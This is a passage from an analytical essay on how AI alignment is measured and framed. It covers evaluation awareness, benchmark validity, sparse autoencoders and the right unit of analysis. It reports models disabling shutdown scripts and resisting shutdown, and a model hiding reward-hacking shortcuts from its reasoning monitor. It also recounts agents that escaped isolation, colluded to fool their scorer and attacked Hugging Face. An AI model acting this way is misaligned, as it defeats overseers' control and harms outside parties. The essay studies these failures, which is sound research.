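The 8 percent figure is less certain than the finding that the rate rose above zero, because 8 percent is the highest of 14 results. If the true rate were 4 percent for every direction and the results were independent, there would still be about an even chance that at least one direction would reach 8 in 100.

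DeepMind's team went further than the evidence when it concluded that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. In a second set of scenarios, about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40 percent of the time. In a third, about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests only 10 percent of the time, and its misbehaviour stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. Anthropic concluded that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but added that this needn't involve scheming, since noticing a test might simply remind a model of its principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also points out that the results don't show that the model is secretly misaligned.

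So the fall from 11 percent to zero probably combined a real improvement with better recognition of tests, and nobody knows how much each contributed. The steering results can't settle this, because steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning, or the directions might have partly represented the model's ethics. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, also couldn't rule out that the low rates it found were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

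Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model kept recognising that it was being tested in a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company chose not to publish the full results because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. That was sensible, because a score of zero would have looked excellent even if the model behaved badly outside the tests.

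### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it took a shortcut to a high score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The run was separate from any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

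By the end of the run, words related to taking shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions were 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

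A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61 percent figure would have been on its own. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by 26 percent, as the signs of them did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts the model didn't mention | 112 | 459 |

The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only a tenth, so it also seems to have described them in fewer or less obvious words. The number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have reported that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown by a quarter.

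This is an example of Goodhart's law, and Google cites this run to explain why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Its size probably depends on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which developers don't always know. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, but that nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

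### Safety scores that follow capability

A measure can also improve for reasons unrelated to the research it is meant to assess. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, developers could present any larger model as a safety advance, which is what the title refers to.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted sum on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to look less safe.

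| Benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
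| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and it was hard to predict which ones would from arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure.

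Calibration shows how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the times it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and what turned out to be true. A lower score is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the score splits into two parts:

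$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Suppose one model is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of the Brier score, which measures calibration error, is zero for each. But the second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, which makes the more accurate model look much better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at 20.1 percent. The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on one model, as long as they leave its accuracy unchanged.

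A high correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. More capable models may spread fewer misconceptions, which is good for their users. But the score would probably have risen without safety research, so the rise is little evidence that the research helped. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

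Later work suggests that the result also depends on how researchers calculate a score. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. When they averaged each model's accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, the results correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they used only accuracy on the safe records, the correlation was 0.16.

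R-Judge's official score has a bigger problem. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that labels everything unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 0.527. So

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

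This program can't tell safe from unsafe at all, but it scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can do so to some extent. The bank's engineers could run the same check on their probe by scoring a program that flags every sentence.

AgentHarm, another of the four, scores a model by how little of a harmful task it completes. A model that tries to help and fails therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses. The top score went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4 percent of the safe records in R-Judge, so its AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence.

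These comparisons between models are also easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

It is still unclear whether a single score can measure how aligned a model is. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 alignment-related behaviours and found that they tend to correlate, which would support using an overall score. But R-Judge, AgentHarm and a third benchmark ranked the same 18 models quite differently, so a developer's choice of model could depend on which benchmark they used. *Pressure Reveals Character* also cites a finding that honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, doesn't correlate with capability. TruthfulQA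 scores may therefore correlate with capability because the benchmark tests knowledge more than honesty. Benchmarks outside safety are also in question. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which recommended eight ways to make them more valid.

### Sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error

DeepMind's interpretability team came to care about proxy measures after it spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and learned very little from doing so.

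For each word it processes, a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything a person could name, because the model seems to represent concepts as combinations of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network trained to convert one of these lists into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuild the original from it. Researchers hoped that each entry in the longer list, called a latent, would stand for one concept, so that they could see what the model was representing by reading the few nonzero latents.

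Training minimises a sum of roughly this form:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active latents})$$

Here *x* is the original list and *x̂* is the rebuilt one, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages active latents.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers tracked reconstruction error for lack of a better measure. Anyone can calculate this error at a given number of active latents and check whether a new design lowers it. A perfect reconstruction from a few understandable latents would have been a major success, but nobody expected one, and the team couldn't say how much a small improvement mattered. The team later said it had learned little in the first six months about whether the latents gave an interpretable account of a model.

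An autoencoder can have no reconstruction error and still find the wrong concepts. Suppose a model uses two numbers, the first for "French" and the second for "question", so a French question might produce (2, 2). An autoencoder with a latent for each concept needs two active latents to reconstruct this, while an autoencoder with a latent for "French question" needs only one. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but training penalizes active latents and so leads to the second, although the model has no "French question" concept.

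*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance.

### Results on a practical task

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried a different measure. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would ever help with ambitious aims, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some useful task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

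They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some test prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak absent from the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to copy out an alarming text in capitals. They expected autoencoders to do well on these new kinds of prompt, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

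The rival method was a linear probe applied directly to the activations. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompts like those in training | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Couldn't fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe |
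| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | 0.039 to 0.048 lower |

The prediction was wrong, since the linear probe was the one that still worked on new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The last row also shows how a loss of information can go unnoticed. Rebuilding the activations made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on new ones it raised the probe's error rate from about one pair in 1,000 to four or five in 100.

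The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the training data. One latent responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for those. The researchers removed such differences, which probably also helped the linear probe and made the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such accidental patterns.

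Other tests gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports that autoencoders didn't consistently beat simple methods even under difficult conditions, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, steer them or detect deception. Smith and colleagues didn't think any one of these results was decisive. They were more worried by how hard it was to find convincing successes, and their team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

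### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team announced a larger change, from hoping to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely to pursuing what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from an aim that matters for safety, choose a task on today's models that would show progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. They can still explore out of curiosity for a limited time, often about two weeks, but then they have to show that their findings make a difference to some task.

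In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team had tools for examining the model's internals, but began with the simpler step of reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told it that allowing shutdown came before everything else, it always complied. Confusion may not explain this behaviour in every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

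### A bad method or a mistaken formulation

Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations for their results, and these point to different kinds of failure:

- The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, so that even a perfect autoencoder would not provide a good detector.
- The autoencoders may have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- Some of the necessary concepts may have been missing from the latents.
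- The latents may have represented accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones.

The first explanation would make the formulation mistaken, at least for this purpose, because even a complete list of the model's concepts wouldn't help anyone detect harmful prompts. The second and third would be failures of method, which better autoencoders could fix. Deleting the misleading latents might fix the fourth. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. The information lost from the rebuilt activations is evidence of a bad method, but doesn't rule out the first explanation.

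Reconstruction error is a clearer case. An autoencoder could achieve low reconstruction error without finding the right concepts, so treating low error as success was a mistake in the formulation, regardless of how well the method worked.

Achieving the larger goal of reverse-engineering whole networks would probably have helped with safety, since someone who understood everything a model computes could presumably tell whether it was planning to deceive people. The team gave up the goal because complete understanding still seemed far off, and because it came to think that safety didn't require it. The criticism that does apply is that the problem was harder than it needed to be.

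The new measure can also be questioned, because Smith and colleagues needed a task with known answers to run a fair comparison. If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can label examples of it and train a probe. Autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as would be the case if a model had a goal people hadn't thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this explains the conflicting evidence. They say autoencoders may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

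Work on Sonnet 4.5 gives some support for this. An autoencoder helped Anthropic's researchers notice that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on their tests during training. But once they knew they wanted to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, steering with directions from simple pairs of sentences worked at least as well as steering with autoencoder features. DeepMind's team also accepts the distinction. It still regards autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovery, but doesn't think this justified how much effort the field had put into them.

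### Objections and replies

One researcher objected that people can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years. If everyone has to show results on a task within weeks, nobody may try to understand intelligence deeply.

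The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagreed about how many. But they thought interpretability already had plenty of these researchers, because such people enjoy the work, and that the next researcher to join would do more good on practical problems. They also described the time limit as a prompt to stop and think, after which a researcher could decide to continue. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps. These replies are reasonable as advice about where one more person should work, but they don't address the worry that a whole field might follow the same advice.

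The team's main example of pragmatic research, the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, came from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, but Lindsey himself has reservations about the method. According to the team, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. That suggests the question about proxy measures matters more when researchers judge their results than when they choose what to try next.

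The team couldn't rule out that full understanding simply needs more time. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, so some of what now looks like error may be structure that nobody has found yet. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also accepts that people might reasonably pursue a more ambitious version, as long as they don't confuse this hope with a belief that current autoencoders work well. But the team replied that the useful results so far had come from partial understanding. It thought that networks have some clear structure alongside a long tail of messy rules, and that progress had been almost entirely on the clear part. It also expected that powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, so anyone who expects it much later has more reason to keep pursuing full understanding.

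Four months before the team's announcement, Potts (2025) defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, and biologists haven't given up. Potts also lists improvements that came from studying how models work, including better image classifiers and better ways to steer language models. Number theory and neural networks once looked like dead ends too, but these examples leave out fields that never recovered.

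Potts concedes that interpretability had not yet produced a clear success for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Potts would rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term but also invest in interpretability, expecting those tests to eventually start failing. Within about two months, Sonnet 4.5 was recognising such tests, and researchers needed to look inside the model to estimate how much that mattered. This is close to a clear success for interpretability, although it was modest and didn't require reverse-engineering the model.

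Potts wanted interpretability research to depend less on AI safety, while DeepMind's team wanted to tie its work more closely to safety. They disagree partly about the aim of interpretability, since Potts also values it for what it can contribute to linguistics and cognitive science. A measure that is too narrow for one of these aims could still be good for the other.

Researchers could test the claim about discovery directly. In one existing exercise, a team trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged others to find it. But the investigators received training data that contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some of them could find the goal with little more than a clever search of the data. A better version would withhold the training data and hide several unrelated behaviours in each model. Half the investigators would get a sparse autoencoder, and the other half would have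 only conversation, written reasoning and simple probes. Some of the models should have nothing hidden, to catch investigators who always report a secret goal.

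## Checking whether the problem is set at the right level

Most safety tests, including searches for hidden goals, examine one model at a time. But some harms depend on interactions among many AI systems, or on how institutions use them. Even an accurate finding about one model may be the wrong evidence for judging those harms.

*The right answer for the wrong question* (Schwartz and Carpenter, 1999) describes a version of this mistake in epidemiology and calls it a Type III error. Researchers want to know why one population differs from another, or from itself at an earlier time, but they study why individuals within a single population differ. They may correctly explain why some people fall ill and others don't without learning why the illness became more common.

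### Who is affected and how many

Lu uses strokes to illustrate the argument in *International comparisons*. Diabetes helps explain why one person has a stroke and a neighbour doesn't. An economic crisis might explain why strokes became more common over time, and different social responses to the crisis might explain why they are more common in one country than another.

Lu also shows how researchers can miss an important cause. Imagine two countries that are alike except that everybody in the first lives in unsafe surroundings and nobody in the second does. Researchers who study only the first country will find that careless or unskilled people get hurt more often. They can't detect the effect of unsafe surroundings, because they have nobody in safe surroundings to compare with. Yet the surroundings are the whole reason the first country has more injuries. In the epidemiologist Geoffrey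 Rose's terms, these researchers have found the "causes of cases" but not the "causes of incidence".

Homelessness is one of Schwartz and Carpenter's three examples. According to O'Donnell (2019), two American academics compared it to musical chairs in 1990. With ten chairs and twelve players, two players end up standing. Speed predicts which two, but coaching the slow players only changes who is left standing. The number left standing falls only if someone adds a chair.

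Studies of homelessness disagree in this way. In *"Causes" of Homelessness*, O'Flaherty (2002) compared studies of American cities with studies of individuals. Rent had a statistically significant effect in eight of the nine city studies he tabulated and in none of the three individual studies. Poverty had a significant effect in all three individual studies but in none of the eight city studies that measured it. This is partly because individual studies cover many kinds of people but few kinds of housing market. O'Flaherty shows that the results would differ even with unlimited data.

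In his model, only people with risk factors such as poverty or mental illness can become homeless, and they become homeless when the homes run out. If a city has *m* people at risk and is *H* homes short, the number of homeless people is

$$h = \min(H, m)$$

Suppose a city is 50 homes short and has 200 people at risk of homelessness. Fifty of them are homeless, so each person at risk has a 25 percent chance of being homeless. If a programme removes the risk factors of 100 people, the other 100 still compete for the same homes. Fifty people are still homeless, and each person still at risk now has a 50 percent chance. Building ten homes would reduce the number of homeless people to 40.

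By the same formula, the individual level is the right one when fewer people are at risk than there are missing homes. If only 30 people were at risk, 30 would be homeless, because everyone else would find some other way to cope with the shortage, such as moving in with relatives. Building ten homes would not reduce that number, but helping ten of the 30 would reduce it to 20. Which case applies to a city has to be checked, and O'Flaherty infers from the city studies that most American cities have more people at risk than missing homes.

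Schwartz and Carpenter chose three cases because the consequences of the error depend on how the two sets of causes are related. In their second case, obesity, the two interact. Researchers scored 8,788 Americans born between 1900 and 1958 on 29 gene variants associated with obesity (UCSF, 2016). People born later didn't carry more of these variants, but the variants had a larger effect on their weight. Genes therefore help explain who is heavier, but the overall rise in Americans' weight points to their environment instead. A researcher who looked only at the later generation might have concluded that obesity was mostly genetic, even though the genes mattered partly because of a change that everyone had lived through.

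The third case is infant mortality, where a risk factor can explain very little about a trend. Suppose a tenth of babies are born small. Of these, 5 percent die, compared with 0.5 percent of the others, so 9.5 babies in every 1,000 die. Hospitals then improve, and the rates fall to 2 percent and 0.2 percent. Now 3.8 in 1,000 die, a fall of 60 percent. But a tenth of babies are still born small, and they are still ten times as likely to die as the others, so someone who studied birth weight would find the same pattern in both periods.

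### What comparisons between models leave out

Alignment researchers usually ask why one model behaves worse than another, or why a model behaves worse in one situation than in another. The answers help a developer choose between models, but they can't reveal the effect of anything that all the models share. For example, if every leading developer trained its models to win users' approval, researchers comparing those models would miss the effect of that training, just as Lu's researchers missed the unsafe surroundings.

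The bank with the lie-detecting probe could make the same mistake. Its engineers might find that the chatbot mostly misleads customers who ask vague questions, which could be true and useful. But if the bank wants to know why twice as many customers misunderstand their accounts as five years ago, the answer may be that it closed its branches, leaving confused customers with no one else to ask. The engineers would never find this in the chatbot's transcripts, because every customer in them has lost the same branches.

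### Arguments for a larger unit

Several critics think alignment research makes this mistake routinely. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) start from a common definition of AI safety as preventing accidents in which a system departs from what its designers intended. They complain that few studies have based their lists of safety problems on real deployments and disasters, and ask whether the vocabulary in those lists is adequate to describe what goes wrong. They think it partly is, but that a fuller account has to include the people and organisations around the system. The definition also leaves out harm that designers intend, such as when a bank builds a chatbot to steer customers towards an expensive loan and it does so.

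In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues named five "abstraction traps" in research on fair machine learning. Abstraction means leaving out details to make a problem manageable, and each trap is a way of leaving out something that matters. All five could catch the bank's engineers:

- **Framing:** they test the chatbot's answers but ignore what customers do after reading them.
- **Portability:** they sell the probe to a hospital, where people mislead patients in other ways.
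- **Formalism:** they define honesty as the percentage of true sentences.
- **Ripple effects:** staff stop checking the chatbot's answers because the probe is there.
- **Solutionism:** they never consider that simpler fees might help customers more than any probe.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) recommends that AI safety researchers look for these traps while they are still formulating a problem. It treats this as only a first step, because introducing the researchers' tools also changes society.

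LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion from economics. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as shareholders do to managers. LaCroix says that misalignment can arise from the system's objectives, from what its principals can't observe or verify, or from conflicts between principals. Fixing one needn't fix the others. A bank's chatbot could have a perfect objective and still give answers nobody can check. It could also be accurate and transparent but serve the bank at its customers' expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering, because institutions have to decide whose interests count and how much misalignment is acceptable.

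LaCroix also writes that an AI system has no values of its own, because people program its objectives. That is a poor description of trained models, but neither the three sources of misalignment nor the conclusion depends on it.

The largest unit is a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, for instance as workers and taxpayers, and that need would shrink if AI did the work. The paper cites a related scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies hand decisions to AI because competition rewards speed. Each handover may look sensible to the people who approve it, because an automated company can act faster, and faster still when it trades with other automated companies.

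A formulation at this level also makes assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. This may not hold, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and stable governments. If AI damaged economies and politics badly enough, it might slow its own progress. That would give people more time to respond, though they might not use it.

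### Three claims that need separate tests

Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the broadest case against treating alignment as a property of one model. He claims that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable even where it is defined, and that solving it would not be enough. Großmann presents these claims as connected, but any one could be true even if the other two were false, so evidence for one shouldn't count as evidence for all three.

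**Alignment is not well defined.** Großmann's best point here is that people have to state the target in advance, rather than judge an AI system by its results. Suppose a system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did great harm, someone who judged by results would call that system misaligned, although it did what everyone wanted at the time. But stating the target is hard when human values, like preferences, conflict and change. AI systems may also change those values, which Großmann calls performative target shift.

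This shows that "human values" is a poor target, but not that every target is. Tax law is contested and changes every year, and accountants still comply with it. The comparison doesn't address the worry that AI systems will shift their own target, since accountants don't usually change the law by filing returns. Other philosophers suggest aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann replies that someone then has to define a fair process. That's true, but people who disagree about what a government should do often accept the same election as fair.

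**Alignment is not solvable.** Großmann cites proofs that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general AI system, whether it is aligned. As he says, these results are about the worst case. No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, yet a programmer can easily prove that a particular short program stops. Likewise, developers don't need to verify every possible AI system if they can build one that is easy to verify. But nobody builds the leading models that way, so the proofs are still a fair warning to anyone who hopes to certify a finished model for use in any setting.

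Großmann adds that rare failures add up. A model that fails once in a million tasks and performs ten million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. That would be tolerable if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were attacks on hospitals. So he has a good case against general guarantees, but a weaker one against the claim that alignment could become good enough for most purposes.

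Alignment is not sufficient, because an AI system can do what people asked and still change its surroundings for the worse. Großmann's example is predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a program sends patrols to whichever has more crime on record. If one district starts with slightly more recorded crime by chance, the patrols go there and record more, so the program keeps sending them back. The gap in recorded crime keeps growing even though every record is accurate.

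Groups of AI systems can also behave worse than their members. In one study that Großmann cites, researchers built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals better than single models, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann admits that none of the studies he cites started with perfectly aligned agents, so they can't quite show that aligned agents produce bad groups.

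A simpler example can, at least for one meaning of "aligned". Suppose 5,000 residents each ask an assistant to write a detailed objection to a new road, and the planning office can read 50 objections a day. Each assistant does what its user wants, and the office now has a 100-day backlog. A defender might answer that a truly aligned assistant would have considered the office. But then "aligned" means something like "good for society", and Großmann can return to his first claim and ask who decides what that is. A broader definition covers more of the harm but is harder to pin down. The most persuasive part of his case is that it is difficult to find a definition that escapes both his first claim and his third.

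### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the agents' actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly through AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

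OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones whose exercise was unintentionally impossible. Together they tried to find a general way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done it mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

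The agents also organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own exercises but teach the group something.

The behaviour of individual models explains much of this. The agents were copies of a few models, and METR found that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, then joined anyway. One agent, quoted by Großmann, reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. If the models had been disposed to refuse, there would have been no attack, however many copies were running. Some good properties carry over from individuals to groups. For example, a group of agents won't break into other people's servers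 if none of its members will.

The incident is therefore weaker evidence for Großmann's claims than it first appears. It doesn't support his first claim, because the agents understood the limits they were breaking. It fits his second, but one failure can't show that success is impossible. It can't establish his third, which is about aligned agents, because these agents weren't aligned.

But a single-model account leaves out much of what made the incident so large. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. When nearly every agent joins, asking what distinguishes the ones that did is no use. This is another example of Lu's invisible cause, and the useful comparison is between agents with a message board and the same agents without one.

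A test of lone agents could be accurate and still fail to predict what they would do as a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent on its own would attack an outside company once in 1,000 runs. Among 1,200 agents, that rate suggests one or two attackers. But there is also a 70 percent chance that at least one agent attacks, and if the others can see it and 90 percent of them follow, there will be over 1,000 attackers.

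The group could also do things that its members couldn't. METR thinks even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Some experiments required an agent to sacrifice its own exercise, which makes sense only if other agents can use the result. However, the group never found its general method of fooling the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

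METR attributes part of the agents' behaviour to a general inclination to help their peers. That inclination is a property of the individual model, but a test would reveal it only if the model had peers. So researchers can study both models and groups in response to the incident. They could give some copies of a model possible exercises and other copies impossible ones, all in a closed environment, and let half the copies in each set exchange messages.

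| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible exercises** | How often the model breaks limits anyway | Whether company alone leads it to break them |
| **Impossible exercises** | Whether frustration is enough | Whether the two together do more than either alone |

If agents given impossible exercises broke limits just as often without messages, the single-model account would be nearly complete. METR couldn't test this on the main model involved because it had no way to query that model.

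### Replies from people who study single models

Researchers who work on single models can accept most of this and reply that their work is necessary, though not sufficient. Their critics largely agree. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control, and LaCroix says a structural account complements technical work and doesn't replace it.

O'Flaherty's model of homelessness helps make "necessary" more precise. An attack requires a willing agent and a way in, just as homelessness requires a person at risk and a missing home. If training had made half of the 700 willing agents refuse, 350 would have remained, and a single success might have been enough for all of them. Better training would mostly have changed which agents did the damage, unless it made almost all of them refuse. But proper isolation might have prevented this attack with the same models. So alignment wasn't strictly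 necessary here, but without it, the isolation has to work every time against agents that look for gaps.

Another reply is that a wider problem may be impossible to work on. Public health leaders defined their field's mission as assuring the conditions for people to be healthy, and critics at Boston University objected more than 20 years ago that this was too broad and took the field into matters of social justice. Similarly, an alignment team that took on competition between companies, the future of work and the legitimacy of governments might describe the danger correctly but find no concrete work to do.

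O'Flaherty (2022) gives a good example in *Frustrated Bus Robbers, Liberal Cat-Lovers, and Keynesian Dentists*. In the 1970s, robbers in Newark kept boarding buses and taking the fares from drivers. People could have blamed lenient judges, absent parents, inequality or capitalism. The transit agency welded lockboxes to the bus floors and stopped drivers from touching the money, and the robberies ended.

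O'Flaherty uses the story to distinguish two kinds of cause. An explanatory cause is one whose changes match the changes in what it explains. A policy cause is one that somebody can change, at an acceptable cost, to get the result they want. The absence of lockboxes was an excellent policy cause, but it didn't explain why robberies had risen, since there had been no lockboxes before the rise either.

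This counts against some arguments for a larger unit, because showing that a harm has causes at the level of society doesn't show that the remedy is there too. But the story doesn't support the narrowest unit either. An agency that studied only which young men were most likely to become robbers would not have thought of lockboxes, because it would have left the bus out of the problem.

### Where to draw the boundary

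These arguments suggest a way to choose the unit for an alignment problem:

1. **Say what the aim would count.** The epidemiologist Leonard Syme, according to *Historical perspective*, taught that the first question to ask was "what's the question?" He then separated why one group has more disease than another from why one member of a group falls ill. An alignment team can ask whether it wants to know which model will cause harm or how much harm there will be.
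2. **Imagine that every unit works perfectly.** If each assistant obeys its user and the planning office still collapses, the unit is too small. It also helps to imagine fixing only one unit. If another simply takes its place, like the next-slowest player in musical chairs, the total depends on something else.
3. **Find a comparison in which the larger cause varies.** This might be another country, an earlier period or a group of agents that can't communicate.
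4. **Widen the boundary one step at a time, and stop when the next step no longer changes what anyone should do.** "Anyone" should include people outside the team, or the team will always stop at the edge of its own job.
5. **Write down what lies outside the boundary and who is looking after it.** If nobody is, the team has found either a condition to add to its problem statement or a reason to widen it.

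For the Hugging Face attack, moving from one model to a group of agents clearly changes what people should do. Developers would test agents together, check that isolated agents are in fact isolated, and give agents a way to report that an exercise is impossible. Moving from the group to the company changes things again, because someone has to be responsible for checking the exercises and the isolation before launch. The next level is competition between companies, which may have encouraged OpenAI to hurry, though METR didn't investigate that. The engineers who run the exercises couldn't do much about competition, but a regulator could, so it belongs in a regulator's version of the problem and probably not in the engineers'.

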